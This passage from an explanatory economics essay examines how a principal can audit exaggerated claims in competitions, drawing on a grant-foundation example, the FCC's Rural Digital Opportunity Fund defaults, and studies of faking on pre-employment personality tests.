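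In the model, an increase in honest taxpayers also doesn't reduce the total number of false reports unless it makes audits pointless, because those still willing to lie do so more often. Likewise, if more taxpayers become willing to lie, each of them lies less often and the total stays the same. In the grant example, suppose half of all weak proposers would never lie. Even if all the others did, only a third of strong claims would be false, and a check would use 8 points to save an average of 6.7. The foundation would never check, and everyone willing to lie would do so safely.

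A principal who can't commit to auditing might rewrite the contract to compensate. Khalil (1997), in *Auditing Without Commitment*, studies a principal who chooses how much a firm should produce and what to pay it, and finds that she accepts some cheating because it gives her a reason to audit. She also audits more often than she would if she could commit. *Project Financing when the Principal Cannot Commit* is closer to the grant case. A financier funds a risky project but can't see its return without an expensive audit, and the entrepreneur's best strategy is to lie about the return some of the time.

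### Making the promise credible

The principal can let somebody else decide whether to check. *Delegation as Commitment* (Mookherjee, 1989) shows that by giving a manager control of tax audits and a simple incentive scheme based on publicly observable totals, a government can do as well as if it could fully commit. It does worse if it keeps control of the audits and commits itself to the same totals.

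If the foundation pays an outside auditor for each lie found, the auditor will have no incentive to check once applicants are honest, and the inspection game will start again. Paying a fee for each completed check avoids this.

The auditor must also be hard to bribe. With a $100,000 grant and a $100,000 fine, a liar would pay up to $200,000 to hide a lie, and a larger fine would raise that amount. Khalil and Lawarree (2006), in *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment*, find that an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise can be completely useless, even if penalties for fraud are very stiff. They see this as a reason to use independent external auditors.

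Another method is to pay for the check before any claims arrive, so that skipping it saves nothing. If the foundation has already paid 7 of the 8 points and can't get them back, only 5% of strong claims have to be false to make the check worthwhile, and about 5% of weak proposers lie, down from 67%. The payment has to be irrecoverable. A foundation that employs its own auditors can always give them other work, so it will still be tempted to skip the check.

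Prepaying wastes money whenever the default would have won without a check. With two proposers and a cost of 8, that happens 40% of the time, but with ten it almost never happens, so a foundation with many applicants loses very little by paying early. *Auditing versus monitoring and the role of commitment* makes a related comparison for a principal who wants someone to work hard. If she can commit, she prefers to see the outcome before deciding how closely to check, but if she can't, she may do better by checking while the work is going on.

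If the foundation needs to check only some of its winners, it can choose them by public draw. It could number the winners, announce that it will check half, and use the last digit of a state lottery result on a fixed date to choose between the odd and even numbers. Anyone could then see which winners it was supposed to check and ask for the results. According to Graetz and colleagues, the American tax authority ran detailed audits of randomly selected taxpayers, mainly to learn how to choose its other audits. A foundation that wants to know how accurate its applicants' claims are has a similar reason to check winners it believes to be honest.

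The principal might also arrange to know less when she decides whether to audit. In *Mediated audits* (Pollrich, 2017), the person with private information reports to a mediator, who then picks a contract at random. The principal sees the contract but not the report, so the mediator can control how much she learns.

Finally, she can choose to check only when the claims can't all be true. Meir and colleagues describe a teacher who knows exactly how many students deserve each grade but not which ones. If more students claim a grade than deserve it, the teacher checks everyone who claimed that grade, or the highest such grade if there are several. In the only equilibrium, all the students are honest and the teacher checks no one, even if the checks would be noisy. The threat is also easier to believe than most, because the teacher has to act on it only when somebody has certainly lied.

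A foundation won't have such exact knowledge, but its past audits may give it a rough idea. If about one project in ten has been worth more than 90, and half of this year's applicants claim more than that, the foundation has good reason to expect a check to find exaggeration.

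## Deciding what happens when the winner fails the check

If the foundation finds that the winning claim is false, it must decide what to do with the grant. It can let the winner keep the grant and perhaps impose a fine, fall back on the default, give the grant to the runner-up without another check, or check the remaining claims in order until it finds a true one.

### Four responses and their effect on honesty

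In the first Ada and Bo example, her project is worth 60, his is worth 40, both know this, and each can tell the truth or claim 100. Suppose the foundation now checks before it pays, catches half of all false winning claims, and imposes no fine. Under the fourth rule, it checks every further claim once it finds a lie.

Bo gains by claiming 100 under all four rules, because an honest 40 loses to an honest 60. Ada's best reply depends on the rule. These are her expected gains when Bo claims 100, in thousands of dollars:

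| If the foundation catches the winner lying, it | Ada claims 60 | Ada claims 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the grant in place | 0 | 50 |
| Takes the default | 0 | 25 |
| Passes the grant to the runner-up unchecked | 50 | 50 |
| Checks down the list until a claim holds | 50 | 25 |

Only the last rule gives Ada a reason to tell the truth. When the foundation catches Bo lying, she gets the grant, but only if she hasn't lied herself. If the foundation gave her the grant without checking her claim, she could lie and still get it.

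None of the rules stops Bo from lying, because half of his lies succeed. If the fine equals the grant, the earlier threshold of 50% still applies when the foundation takes the default or checks down the list. If a caught winner keeps the grant and pays only that fine, the foundation has to catch every lie to deter lying.

Passing the grant to the runner-up without a check can fail to deter lying even when the check probability looks high enough. Suppose ten applicants all claim 100, the grant and the fine are $100,000 each, and the check probability is 60%. The liar who comes first loses $20,000 on average, but the one who comes second gains $60,000. A draw decides the order, so each applicant expects to gain $4,000. An honest applicant would expect nothing, because the nine liars would rank higher and the foundation stops at second place. As a group, the liars keep the whole grant and pay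 only the fine, just as they would if the foundation let the winner keep the grant after failing the check.

Checking down the list until a claim holds closes this gap. It requires no extra checks if everyone is honest, because the first claim always holds, but it can require many if the threat fails. If 40% of the claims near the top of a long list are false, the foundation needs 1.7 checks on average to find one that holds, and if 90% are false, it needs ten.

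A good runner-up also makes the promise to check easier to believe. In the earlier example without commitment, a weak proposer lied 67% of the time, and exposing a lie saved the foundation 20 points because the foundation renewed last year's grant instead. If it could turn to an honest runner-up whose project was worth 10 points more than that grant, it would save 30 points. It would then check even if only 27% of strong claims were false, and weak proposers would lie 36% of the time.

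### Contests with more than one equilibrium

*Deterrence in Rank-Order Tournaments* (Curry and Mongrain, 2009) studies contests in which competitors start level and can cheat to get ahead, for example by taking steroids or doctoring accounts. The same rules can have several equilibria, because what a contestant gains by cheating depends on whether the others cheat.

Suppose two equal contestants compete for a $100,000 prize. A cheat always beats an honest rival, and otherwise each wins half the time. The organiser catches a cheating winner 60% of the time and then gives the prize to nobody. Against an honest rival, an honest contestant receives $50,000 on average and a cheat $40,000, so if both are honest, neither has a reason to cheat. Against a cheat, an honest contestant receives nothing and a cheat $20,000 on average, so if both cheat, neither has a reason to become honest. The same level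 of checking can therefore leave both honest or both cheating, depending on what they expect of each other. To rule out the equilibrium in which both cheat, the organiser would have to catch every cheating winner.

Now suppose the prize goes to the best contestant who did not cheat. Being honest against a cheat is then worth $60,000, because the honest contestant wins whenever the organiser catches the cheat. Cheating is still worth only $20,000, so the dirty equilibrium disappears. The check probability needed to guarantee a clean contest falls from 100% to 50%. Curry and Mongrain likewise find that re-awarding the prize reduces the problem of multiple equilibria and the monitoring needed.

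They find that checking the winner more often than the loser further reduces the number of checks needed. In the example, someone who cheats against an honest rival always wins, so checking the loser would never catch them. Checking only the winner half of the time therefore deters cheating as well as checking both contestants half of the time, and takes an average of half a check per contest instead of one.

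Prizes for people who don't win can help too. If the organiser pays $80,000 for first place and $20,000 for second, and a caught cheat gets neither, an honest entrant facing an honest rival still earns $50,000 on average, but a check probability of only 37.5% is now enough to deter cheating. Unlike the consolation payments the foundation considered earlier, this doesn't raise the total cost of the prizes.

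### When one contestant starts ahead

Stowe and Gilpatric (2010), in *Cheating and enforcement in asymmetric rank-order tournaments*, find that the leader has more incentive to cheat than the trailing contestant when audits are rare. The trailing contestant, who needs to catch up and has less to lose, has more incentive when audits are common.

Suppose the leader wins 70% of the time if both contestants are honest or both cheat, 80% if only she cheats, and 50% if only the trailer does. The organiser audits each with the same probability and disqualifies any cheat it finds, in which case the other contestant wins unless the organiser has caught both. The equilibrium changes with the chance of an audit:

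| Chance of an audit | How often the leader cheats | How often the trailer cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Always | Always |
| 19% | 99% | 74% |
| 30% | Never | Always |
| 45% | Never | Never |

When audits are rare, the leader has to expect the trailer to cheat, which would cut her chance of winning from 70% to 50%. She can restore it to 70% by cheating too. When audits are more frequent, cheating puts her 70% chance of winning honestly at risk, while the trailer risks only a 30% chance.

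Because the two respond to different audit rates, auditing them equally is wasteful. In Stowe and Gilpatric's model, the organiser can stop all cheating at lower cost by letting the chance of an audit depend on who was ahead at the start or on who won. In the example, the savings are large:

| Rule that keeps both contestants honest | Audits per 100 contests |
|---|---|
| Audit each contestant 40% of the time | 80 |
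| Audit the leader 12.5% of the time and the trailer 40% | 53 |
| Audit only the winner, 40% of the time | 40 |
| Audit only the winner, 12.5% of the time if the leader wins and 40% if the trailer does | 21 |

An organiser with too few audits to stop all cheating can still improve matters by auditing both contestants or neither, instead of deciding separately for each. This prevents one cheat from winning just because an audit caught only the other.

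Stowe and Gilpatric also cite an experiment by Evans and colleagues in which contestants responded more to the chance of an audit than to the size of the penalty. Laske found the reverse among people who were not competing and who saw only one audit rate. The foundation should therefore be careful about applying results from one setting to the other.

### The rural broadband auction of 2020

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, checked only the winners of its 2020 subsidy auction. The Rural Digital Opportunity Fund offered up to $16 billion over ten years to companies that would bring broadband to rural areas without it. Companies competed by asking for less money, but the auction also gave priority to higher speeds and lower latency (the delay before data arrive), according to USAC's *Rural Digital Opportunity Fund*, a page by the programme's administrator.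 As in highway bidding, a company could improve its position with a promise that nobody could test unless it won.

Before the auction, each company filed a short application about its basic legal, financial and technical abilities. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2023) records that 386 companies qualified and that 180 of them won a total of $9.23 billion. The FCC waited until after the auction to ask for a long application, which included a network design certified by an engineer, financial projections, audited accounts and a letter from a bank.

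The FCC chose this order because it wanted as many bidders as possible, and it relied on the second review to remove any unqualified winners, according to the D.C. Circuit's *LTD Broadband, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission and United States of America* (2025). A full review of every bidder would have more than doubled the number of companies the FCC had to examine, and the paperwork might have kept some bidders away.

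### Two large winners turned down

The largest winner was LTD Broadband, a wireless provider in the Midwest with about 15,000 customers. It won $1.32 billion to serve more than half a million locations in 15 states. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, won $885.5 million to serve about 643,000 locations in 35 states.

In August 2022, twenty months after announcing the results, the FCC (2022) rejected both. LTD had not obtained the required carrier status in seven states on time, and the FCC concluded that LTD could not reasonably be expected to build such a large network. A later notice, quoted in Fierce Network's *Etheric and GigFire hit with $22M in penalties for RDOF defaults*, also described several of LTD's cost assumptions as unrealistic.

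The FCC cited speed tests showing that Starlink's service was getting slower, with upload speeds well below the required 20 megabits per second. It also objected that customers would have to buy a $600 dish. Competitors had helped make this case. Ferraro (2022), in *FCC commissioner 'surprised' to learn of Starlink RDOF rejection*, reports that the rival satellite company Viasat had sent the FCC speed data, and that trade groups for fibre and rural providers had submitted their own analysis. Rivals can save the checker work by supplying evidence, but they have an interest in the result, and a rule that gave them the winner's prize would strengthen that interest.

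SpaceX appealed, and in December 2023 the commissioners voted three to two to uphold the rejection (FCC, *Order on Review*, 2023). According to Payload, a space industry newsletter, SpaceX said it was "deeply disappointed" and that Starlink was arguably the only way to connect many rural Americans immediately. Brendan Carr, who dissented, accused the majority of inventing a new standard and applying it only to Starlink, out of political hostility to SpaceX's owner, Elon Musk. Jessica Rosenworcel, the FCC's chair, strongly denied that Musk's politics played any part.

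Simington (2023), the other dissenter, objected in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Nathan Simington* that the FCC had held Starlink in 2022 to speeds it had promised for 2025. Starlink already had half a million subscribers, while many other winners had not yet built anything. His objection matters for any check of promises about the future, because only a company with a working service can fail a speed test. By Simington's account, the majority answered that the other winners relied on proven technologies such as fibre. That is a reasonable basis for a forecast, but the FCC already knew that Starlink's technology was new when it let the company bid.

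LTD argued in court that the FCC should have checked only that its application was complete and had the backing of an engineer and a bank, and that the FCC had singled it out because its bids were so large. In June 2025 the D.C. Circuit rejected both arguments. Before the auction, the FCC had promised an in-depth review, and it had good reason to look harder at a small company that planned to do far more than it had ever done. Based on their model, Stowe and Gilpatric likewise recommend more audits for a contestant who wins from behind.

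LTD also argued that it should have kept at least part of its award. The court found nothing in the record that would have let the FCC separate the areas LTD could serve from those it couldn't. SpaceX did not take its own case to court, so the ruling does not settle the dispute over Starlink.

### What it cost to default

By 2025, winners had defaulted on $3.3 billion of the $9.2 billion, according to a count by the Benton Institute, a broadband policy non-profit, reported by Fierce Network. LTD and Starlink account for two thirds of the defaulted money. An earlier Benton analysis, described by Telecompetitor, found more than $3.1 billion in defaults before the FCC's final approval and $112.8 million after it. The late review therefore caught most of the failed awards before the FCC had paid for them.

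The penalties were small. The FCC set a base fine of $3,000 for each census block group, the small area that companies bid on, and capped the total at 15% of the support for those areas. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Proposes $22 Million Fine Against LTD Over RDOF* (2023) reports that the FCC proposed fining LTD $21.7 million in December 2023. It had already proposed a $2.3 million fine in 2022, according to Telecompetitor. The two proposed fines total less than 2% of LTD's award.

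The formula V/(V + L) gives an idea of how much this deters false promises. If the whole award counted as the prize, the FCC would have had to catch 98% of them before paying. But most of a subsidy is spent on building the network, so the prize is smaller. If a tenth of the award were profit, the FCC would have had to catch 85%, or only 40% with a fine at the 15% cap.

A small fine also attracts bidders who don't know whether they can deliver. They can bid low, win, work out their costs in detail and then decide whether to go ahead. *A Troubled Rural Digital Opportunity Fund Program Comes Due* (Neenan, 2025) reports this complaint from rural electric cooperatives, which said that some winners had underbid local competitors and wanted to leave once the deal looked less attractive.

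Leaving after approval is more expensive. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Issues Guidance on Federal Broadband Funding Defaults, Rejects Amnesty Proposal* (2024), a company that withdraws completely has to return all the support it has received, but if it gives up only some of its areas, the FCC recovers nothing until the building period ends. In 2024 a coalition of trade groups, local governments and consumer groups asked for lighter penalties, so that companies would abandon doomed projects in time for another subsidy programme to cover those areas. The FCC refused, noting warnings that excusing companies from repayment would encourage bad actors, as quoted in Community Networks' *FCC Rejects Broader Relief For Growing List Of RDOF Defaulters*.

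A heavy penalty discourages false promises before the auction, but afterwards it gives a struggling winner a reason to hold on to an area that someone else could serve. A penalty that rises the longer the winner waits to give up the area would reduce the delay, although the low starting rate would make careless bids cheaper.

### The areas left without a provider

When a winner failed the check, the FCC defaulted to funding nobody. It had kept no losing bidders in reserve, so about 1.9 million of the 5.2 million locations lost their planned service. Turning to the runners-up after twenty months would have been difficult because they had asked for more money and their costs had changed. To keep that option, the FCC would have needed to review the winners much faster or require losing bidders to hold their offers open.

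Some areas could instead join the newer $42.45 billion federal Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which excluded locations with an existing award. The 2022 rejections came early enough for areas to do this. The telecoms company Lumen gave up its remaining areas on June 6, 2025, the last day for states to count them as eligible, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Lumen Fully Exited from Rural Digital Opportunity Fund*. Areas that lose their provider later may get neither subsidy. Providers are still withdrawing. In October 2026, the cable company Spectrum pulled Cox out of its commitment to serve 8,212 locations, although Cox had already built to many of them (Neenan, 2026, *Spectrum Pulling Cox from Rural Digital Opportunity Fund*).

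Areas that lost the subsidy usually still got some new service. In *Already Being Built*, Wallsten (2026) compared the subsidised areas with areas whose winners the FCC had rejected or who had withdrawn. Between June 2022 and December 2025, the share of locations that could buy a connection of 100 megabits per second down and 20 up rose by 49 percentage points in the subsidised areas and by 30 points in the others. After matching similar areas, Wallsten attributes 17 points to the subsidy. On average across all subsidised locations, service arrived about four months sooner.

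A study by the Phoenix Center, a policy research group, supports this. It found that about 70% of the subsidies it examined paid for networks that companies would have built anyway, according to Keith (2026) in *Phoenix Center Study Says Rural Digital Fund Subsidies Weren't Necessary*.

These results make the default look better than the number of abandoned locations suggests. If another company will probably serve an area without a subsidy, paying a more expensive runner-up may not be worthwhile. Some of the foundation's rejected projects will also find money elsewhere, so it should consider whether the next project on its list is likely to do so before funding it.

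### Why a default does not prove a lie

We can't tell from the defaults how many bidders exaggerated. The FCC called LTD's violation "willful", but under the relevant law that means only that the company acted consciously, whether or not it intended to break a rule. The FCC also encouraged some of the defaults. In July 2021 it wrote to winners about areas that might already have broadband, and it later waived the fines for companies that gave those areas up.

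LTD's low cost estimates could reflect deliberate exaggeration, honest optimism, or the winner's curse. In Starlink's case, the two sides disagreed about how a new technology would perform three years later, and a company can be wrong about that without lying.

A company may make a false statement without knowing it is false. Monster Broadband told the FCC that its lawyer had applied for carrier status in Tennessee in January 2021, but the lawyer had never contacted the state's utility commission. The company's executives swore that they had not known this until 2022. After reviewing the correspondence between the company and the lawyer, the FCC accepted the executives' account and let the award go ahead (*Rural Digital Opportunity Fund Support for 80 Winning Bids*, 2022).

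That decision depended on records of what the company believed at the time. A foundation that plans to punish lies more severely than mistakes will need similar records, so it could require applicants to keep the internal forecasts behind their claims and to hand them over if they win.

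## Judging whether the most inflated claim has won

Whether a selection picks the proposer who exaggerated most depends mainly on how much proposers differ in their exaggeration, not on how much they exaggerate on average. LTD Broadband won more money than any other company in the rural broadband auction and then failed the check, but that is not enough to conclude that it had exaggerated most.

If every grant applicant adds 20 points, the best project still wins. But if Ada tells the truth about a project worth 60 and Bo adds 25 points to one worth 40, Bo wins by 65 to 60. Unequal exaggeration doesn't always change the order. When proposers who differ only in the quality of their projects face a proportional penalty, those with better projects exaggerate less but still make higher claims. A worse project can win when proposers would exaggerate by different amounts even if their projects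 were equally good.

### The three parts of a claim

A claim is the sum of the project's true value, the proposer's honest error and the exaggeration. Suppose that each part varies among proposers independently of the others and follows a normal distribution. If the standard deviations are σ_v for value, σ_e for error and σ_x for exaggeration, the standard deviation of claims is

S = √(σ_v² + σ_e² + σ_x²).

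The highest of n claims is on average S × M(n) above the average claim. M(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, which is 0.56 for two proposers and 1.54 for ten. Each part contributes to this lead in proportion to its variance, so exaggeration contributes the fraction σ_x²/S². Multiplying that fraction by the lead gives the winner's average excess over a typical proposer:

excess in one part = (variance of that part ÷ S) × M(n).

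If there are ten proposers, true value and honest error each have a standard deviation of 1, and exaggeration has a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, then S is 1.5 and the winning claim is about 2.31 above the average claim. True value accounts for four ninths of that lead, or 1.03, and honest error for the same amount. Exaggeration accounts for the remaining ninth, or 0.26, on top of the 0.5 that a typical proposer adds. Honest error and exaggeration together therefore put the winning claim 1.78 above the project's true value.

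| How proposers exaggerate | Winner's true value, above average | Winner's exaggeration | Winning claim minus true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1.09 | 0 | 1.09 |
| Everyone adds 0.5 | 1.09 | 0.50 | 1.59 |
| Average 0.5, standard deviation 0.5 | 1.03 | 0.76 | 1.78 |
| Average 0.5, standard deviation 1 | 0.89 | 1.39 | 2.28 |
| Average 0.5, standard deviation 1.5 | 0.75 | 2.18 | 2.93 |

If one unit is 10 points and the average project is worth 50, the winner among honest proposers claims 72 and is worth 61. In the last row, the winner claims 87 and is worth 57. The gap between claim and truth has grown from 11 points to 29, but the foundation has lost only about 3 points of value, so a winner that falls far short of its claim may still have been a fairly good choice.

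With two proposers, there is an exact formula for the chance that the higher claim is also the more exaggerated one:

1/2 + arcsin(σ_x/S)/π.

The chance that the higher of two claims is the more exaggerated one is 61% when the standard deviation of exaggeration is 0.5 and 76% when it is 1.5. Replacing σ_x with σ_v gives the chance that the higher claim belongs to the better project, which is 73% in the first case and 66% in the second. Both chances are 70% when exaggeration varies as much as true value. With ten proposers, the winner has usually exaggerated more than most, but not necessarily the most. In the last row of the table, the biggest exaggeration averages 2.81 and the winner's averages 2.18.

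Adding competitors increases the winner's lead but doesn't change the share of it that each part contributes. In the last row, going from ten proposers to a hundred raises the winner's true value from 0.75 to 1.22 and the gap between claim and truth from 2.93 to 4.45.

The normal distribution doesn't describe exaggeration very well, though. In the last row it implies that more than a third of proposers understate their projects. More plausibly, most people are honest and a few lie a lot. Suppose one proposer in twenty exaggerates enough to beat every honest claim. With ten proposers, the winner's true value then averages 0.69, compared with 1.09 if everyone were honest. With a hundred, the averages are 0.77 and 1.77. A large field almost always contains several liars, so the honest proposers have little effect on the result.

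### Proposers with less to lose

Some proposers may exaggerate more than others because the same rules threaten them less or because they want the prize more. An applicant who never plans to apply again doesn't mind a ban, and one with poor records may expect an audit to find nothing.

Under a flat penalty, one such person can be enough. Suppose the foundation catches half of all false winning claims, withholds the grant from liars and fines them $110,000. Nine applicants value the grant at $100,000. Catching 48% of false winning claims is enough to deter them, so they tell the truth. The tenth values the grant at $150,000 because it would also lead to a job. Deterring this person would require catching 58%, so this person claims 100 whatever the project is worth and always has the highest claim. The other nine still have no reason to lie. Before the check, the apparent winner's project is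 worth 50 on average, while the best of the ten projects is worth 91 on average.

A proportional penalty limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. In the earlier example with two proposers, each expected to lose $2,000 per point of exaggeration and claimed 50 plus half the project's value. Now suppose that Ada expects to lose only $1,000 per point, and that Bo doesn't know this and claims as before. Ada's best claim is 75 plus half her project's value, up to 100, where she is certain to win:

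| Ada's project is worth | Ada claims | She beats Bo if his project is worth less than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 50 |
| 30 | 90 | 80 |
| 50 or more | 100 | Any value |

Ada wins 88% of the time, and the foundation gets a project worth 58 on average instead of 67. If Bo found out, he would probably claim more as well.

A proposer who minds lying less is in much the same position as one who faces a smaller penalty. Kartik represents the dislike of lying by a number k that multiplies the loss from every lie. If competing proposers had different values of k, those with the lowest k would tend to exaggerate most.

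People seem to differ in how much they exaggerate. Mueller-Hanson (2002), in *Impression Management Strategy and Faking Behavior in the Self-Report Measurement of Personality*, asked 489 psychology students to take a personality test both honestly and as if applying for a job. Some raised their scores substantially and others hardly at all. Students who cared less about rules, were less emotionally stable, worried more about their image and were readier to manipulate others were more likely to think faking was possible and acceptable, to plan to fake, and then to do it. *Testing personality in student selection* (2025) likewise found that people's dispositions predicted faking, while features of their situation did not.

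Willingness to exaggerate doesn't guarantee success. In *Individual Difference Variables and the Occurrence and Effectiveness of Faking Behavior*, a study of job interviews, people who scored low on honesty and humility reported more faking, but in the field study, those who reported more faking were not clearly more successful. An interviewer can ask a follow-up question or notice a bad lie, which isn't possible when someone only enters a number on a form.

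### Job applicants and personality tests

Hiring offers a way to test these predictions, because many employers give applicants personality questionnaires and favour the highest scorers. Applicants can easily guess which answer an employer wants to a statement such as "I am a productive person", and the employer can hardly check whether the answer is true. Psychologists call deliberate distortion of the answers "faking".

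*The Impact of Response Distortion on Preemployment Personality Testing and Hiring Decisions* (Rosse, Stecher and colleagues, 1998) compared 197 job applicants at a property management firm at a Colorado ski resort with 73 current employees. The applicants sought mostly seasonal jobs, such as housekeeper and front desk clerk. The researchers mixed the personality questions with items from a scale designed to detect people who deliberately make themselves look good. The employees knew that managers would not see their individual answers, so they had little reason to fake.

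Applicants scored about one standard deviation higher than employees on the faking scale. Their scores also varied widely, and 13% scored at least three standard deviations above the employees' average, which Rosse and colleagues called extreme. They then ranked the 162 applicants with complete data by conscientiousness, the trait that best predicts job performance. If the firm had hired the top 5%, seven of the eight new employees would have been extreme fakers.

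The scale doesn't show what anyone's honest answers would have been, and someone who really is unusually well behaved can score high on it without lying. Its average correlation with the six aspects of conscientiousness was about 0.23 among existing employees, compared with 0.43 among applicants. The seven probably included some conscientious people who had told the truth.

Peterson, Griffith and Converse (2009), in *Examining the Role of Applicant Faking in Hiring Decisions*, measured faking more directly. They visited psychology classes at an American university, introduced themselves as consultants and invited students to apply for a customer service job that didn't exist. The 370 students took a conscientiousness test as part of the application. After learning the truth, they took it again with instructions to be honest. Of these students, 132 had already taken the test in class a month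 earlier. The researchers counted a student as a faker if the application score was more than about 8 points above the honest score, on a scale from 12 to 60.

The two studies defined fakers differently, but in both, fakers made up a larger share of the people hired when the employer was more selective:

| Share of applicants hired | Extreme fakers among those hired (Rosse and colleagues) | Fakers among those hired (Peterson and colleagues) |
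|---|---|---|
| All | 13% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 23% | Not reported |
| 30% | 33% | 29.7% |
| 20% | 44% | 28.4% |
| 10% | 56% | 40.5% |
| 5% | 88% | Not reported |

None of the fakers in the student study would have got the job with their honest scores at the 10% and 20% hiring rates, and almost none would have at 30%. Still, most of the people hired at each of these rates were not fakers, so those with the most inflated scores did not fill every place.

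In the student results, exaggeration also depended on true value. Students with low honest scores had more room to exaggerate, and the correlation between honest scores and the amount of faking was −0.52. Part of that correlation is arithmetic, because a student who happens to score low on the honest test will tend to show a bigger difference between the two tests, even without faking more than others. Both scores had a standard deviation of a little over 8 points. If faking had been independent of honest scores, the standard deviation of applicants' scores would have risen to about 12. A research summary in *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* (2021) reports that faking raises average scores and reduces their spread, which also conflicts with independence.

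When the parts of a claim are related, the formula must use each part's covariance with the claim, which measures how much the two vary together, instead of the part's variance. With the students' figures, the highest scorer among ten applicants would be about 13 points above the average applicant. Only 5 of those points would appear in an honest score, and the other 8 would come from faking and from chance differences between the two tests. This applicant would score nearly 60, the maximum, but only about 49 when answering honestly, which is still above the average honest score of 43.

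### How the people hired perform

Several studies have looked at people who were hired. Tett and Simonet (2021), in *Applicant Faking on Personality Tests*, describe 2007 research by Griffith and colleagues, who retested employees six months after they were hired. Some who had scored high as applicants scored lower the second time, and the employer would have made substantially different hiring choices using the later scores. Tett and Simonet report that Mueller-Hanson and colleagues found similar results in 2003.

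In *The Impact of Applicant Faking on Selection Measures*, Donovan, Dwight and Schneider (2014) followed 162 people hired to sell pharmaceuticals. About half had faked on at least one of the qualities tested, and the fakers performed worse at work. This is the closest evidence here to a check of the winners, but it doesn't show how the rejected applicants would have performed, so we can't tell how much the employer lost by its choices.

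Faking may also predict worse behavior at work. Tett and Simonet cite three studies that found this correlation. An employer who hires a faker may therefore get someone less conscientious than the score suggests and more willing to break rules, though most fakers may never do anything seriously wrong.

### Whether faking makes the tests less useful

Many psychologists have replied that faking hardly matters. Their main evidence concerns a test's validity, which they usually measure by the correlation between scores and later job performance. Rosse and colleagues cite several studies in which adjusting scores for faking did not noticeably raise this correlation. They also cite a 1996 meta-analysis by Ones and colleagues in which scores on scales like Rosse's had almost no correlation with job performance.

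Some go further and treat faking as a useful skill. An applicant who can work out what an employer wants and present it convincingly may be able to do the same with customers. Tett and Simonet reject this view but cite a 1998 study by Tull in which people who faked more sold more. In 2020, Watts and colleagues found no such link among retail salespeople. Tett and Simonet object that even if faking predicts performance, the test no longer measures the trait it was meant to measure. This matters less to an employer who only wants good employees, but it makes the test hard to improve or to combine sensibly with other tests.

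The three-part formula helps explain why both sides can point to evidence. In the model with independent, normal parts, the correlation between claims and true value is σ_v/S, and the winner's average true value is this correlation multiplied by σ_v and by M(n). In the earlier example, exaggeration with a standard deviation of 0.5 lowers the correlation only from 0.71 to 0.67 and the winner's average true value only from 1.09 to 1.03. Different people may win, and their claims may be much less accurate, but the principal loses little. If the standard deviation is 1.5, the correlation falls to 0.49 and the loss is noticeably larger.

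Rosse and colleagues argue that a correlation can miss what happens at the top of the list. It describes all the applicants, while an employer who hires one in twenty cares mostly about the highest scores. If a few heavy fakers take most of the top places, the test can still separate ordinary applicants from poor ones but do very little to identify the best. Rare but extreme liars create this problem, and assuming a normal distribution hides it.

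The newest evidence suggests that faking does reduce validity. Loy, Christiansen and colleagues (2025), in *Personality test validity differs between low-stakes and high-stakes employment settings*, compared studies of people whose jobs depended on the test with studies of people who had little at stake. The average correlation with performance was 0.13 in 215 high-stakes studies and 0.17 in 20 low-stakes ones. The difference was much larger in the studies they could match, where the correlation was 0.12 when stakes were high and 0.27 when they were low. An employer who hires the highest scorer of ten can expect someone 0.42 standard deviations better than the average applicant if the correlation is 0.27, but only 0.18 better if it is 0.12.

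Loy and colleagues attribute the difference to faking. Other differences between applicants and existing employees could explain some of it, although matching should reduce that problem. The high-stakes correlations are still above zero, so the tests retain some value. The results suggest that faking makes a weak predictor weaker, and that studies of people with nothing to gain overstate how well a test will work in a real competition.

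Employers can reduce the effect by adding information that applicants can't easily inflate. When Peterson and colleagues combined conscientiousness scores with a cognitive ability test, weighting ability more heavily, fakers fell from 40.5% to 29.7% of hires at the 10% hiring rate. That difference could be due to chance, because only 37 people would have been hired. At the 30% rate, fakers fell from 29.7% to 20.7% of hires, a statistically significant drop.

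In the ski resort data, subtracting a measure of faking from the score reduced the number of extreme fakers from seven to four among the top eight, but only from nine to eight among the top sixteen. The person with the highest adjusted score had originally ranked fourteenth. Rosse and colleagues warn that an employer may find it hard to justify such adjustments without evidence that they improve predictions of performance.

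### Why honest candidates still win elections

Elections resemble these competitions because voters have to choose between promises they can't test until somebody has won. Callander and Wilkie (2007) model candidates who can misrepresent what they would do in office and who differ in their willingness to lie. They find that elections favour candidates who are more willing to lie, but that more honest candidates still win a significant share. The possibility of lying also changes how all the candidates campaign, so someone who assumes they are equally honest will misread what they say.

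A version of the grant example shows how honest applicants can keep winning. Suppose two applicants compete and the foundation checks no claims. Half of all applicants always tell the truth, while the other half say whatever gives them the best chance of winning. Projects in both groups are worth between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. If the foundation believed every claim, liars would claim 100 and beat every honest rival.

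A foundation that understands this will distrust a claim of 100, because it almost certainly comes from a liar whose project is worth 50 on average. It would rather fund an applicant who claims 70. Liars would then do better to claim 70, which would make that claim less trustworthy too. In equilibrium, they spread their claims between 59 and 100, with more of them near the top, so the foundation expects any project with a claim in that range to be worth about 59. It therefore chooses at random between two applicants who both claim more than 59.

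An honest applicant now beats a liar 21% of the time instead of never. The liar still wins whenever the honest project is worth less than 59, and half the time when it is worth more. The foundation gets 57 points on average, compared with 54 if it believes every claim and 67 if everyone is honest. Honest applicants with excellent projects bear much of the burden, because the foundation treats a true claim of 95 no better than one of 60.

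Doubting high claims works less well if the competition attracts liars. Fehrler, Fischbacher and Schneider (2019) point out that the credibility of campaign promises depends on who decides to run. In their model and laboratory experiment, people first compete for their party's nomination and then make promises to voters. According to the University of Bath's *Game theory experiment exposes trust issues in political campaigning*, the study indicates that candidates who lie more have a better chance of gaining office. If liars made up four fifths of the grant applicants instead of half, even a suspicious foundation would average only 53 points, hardly better than choosing at random.

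## Discounting the winning claim

A foundation that has run earlier competitions can compare what applicants claimed with what their projects turned out to be worth. It can then use that comparison to estimate the value of a new winner's project.

### The correction, with an example

For each past project whose true value it knows, the foundation subtracts that value from the claim. The result, the *gap*, includes both exaggeration and honest error, but the foundation doesn't need to separate them to make a forecast. It then calculates the average and standard deviation of the gaps and of the true values.

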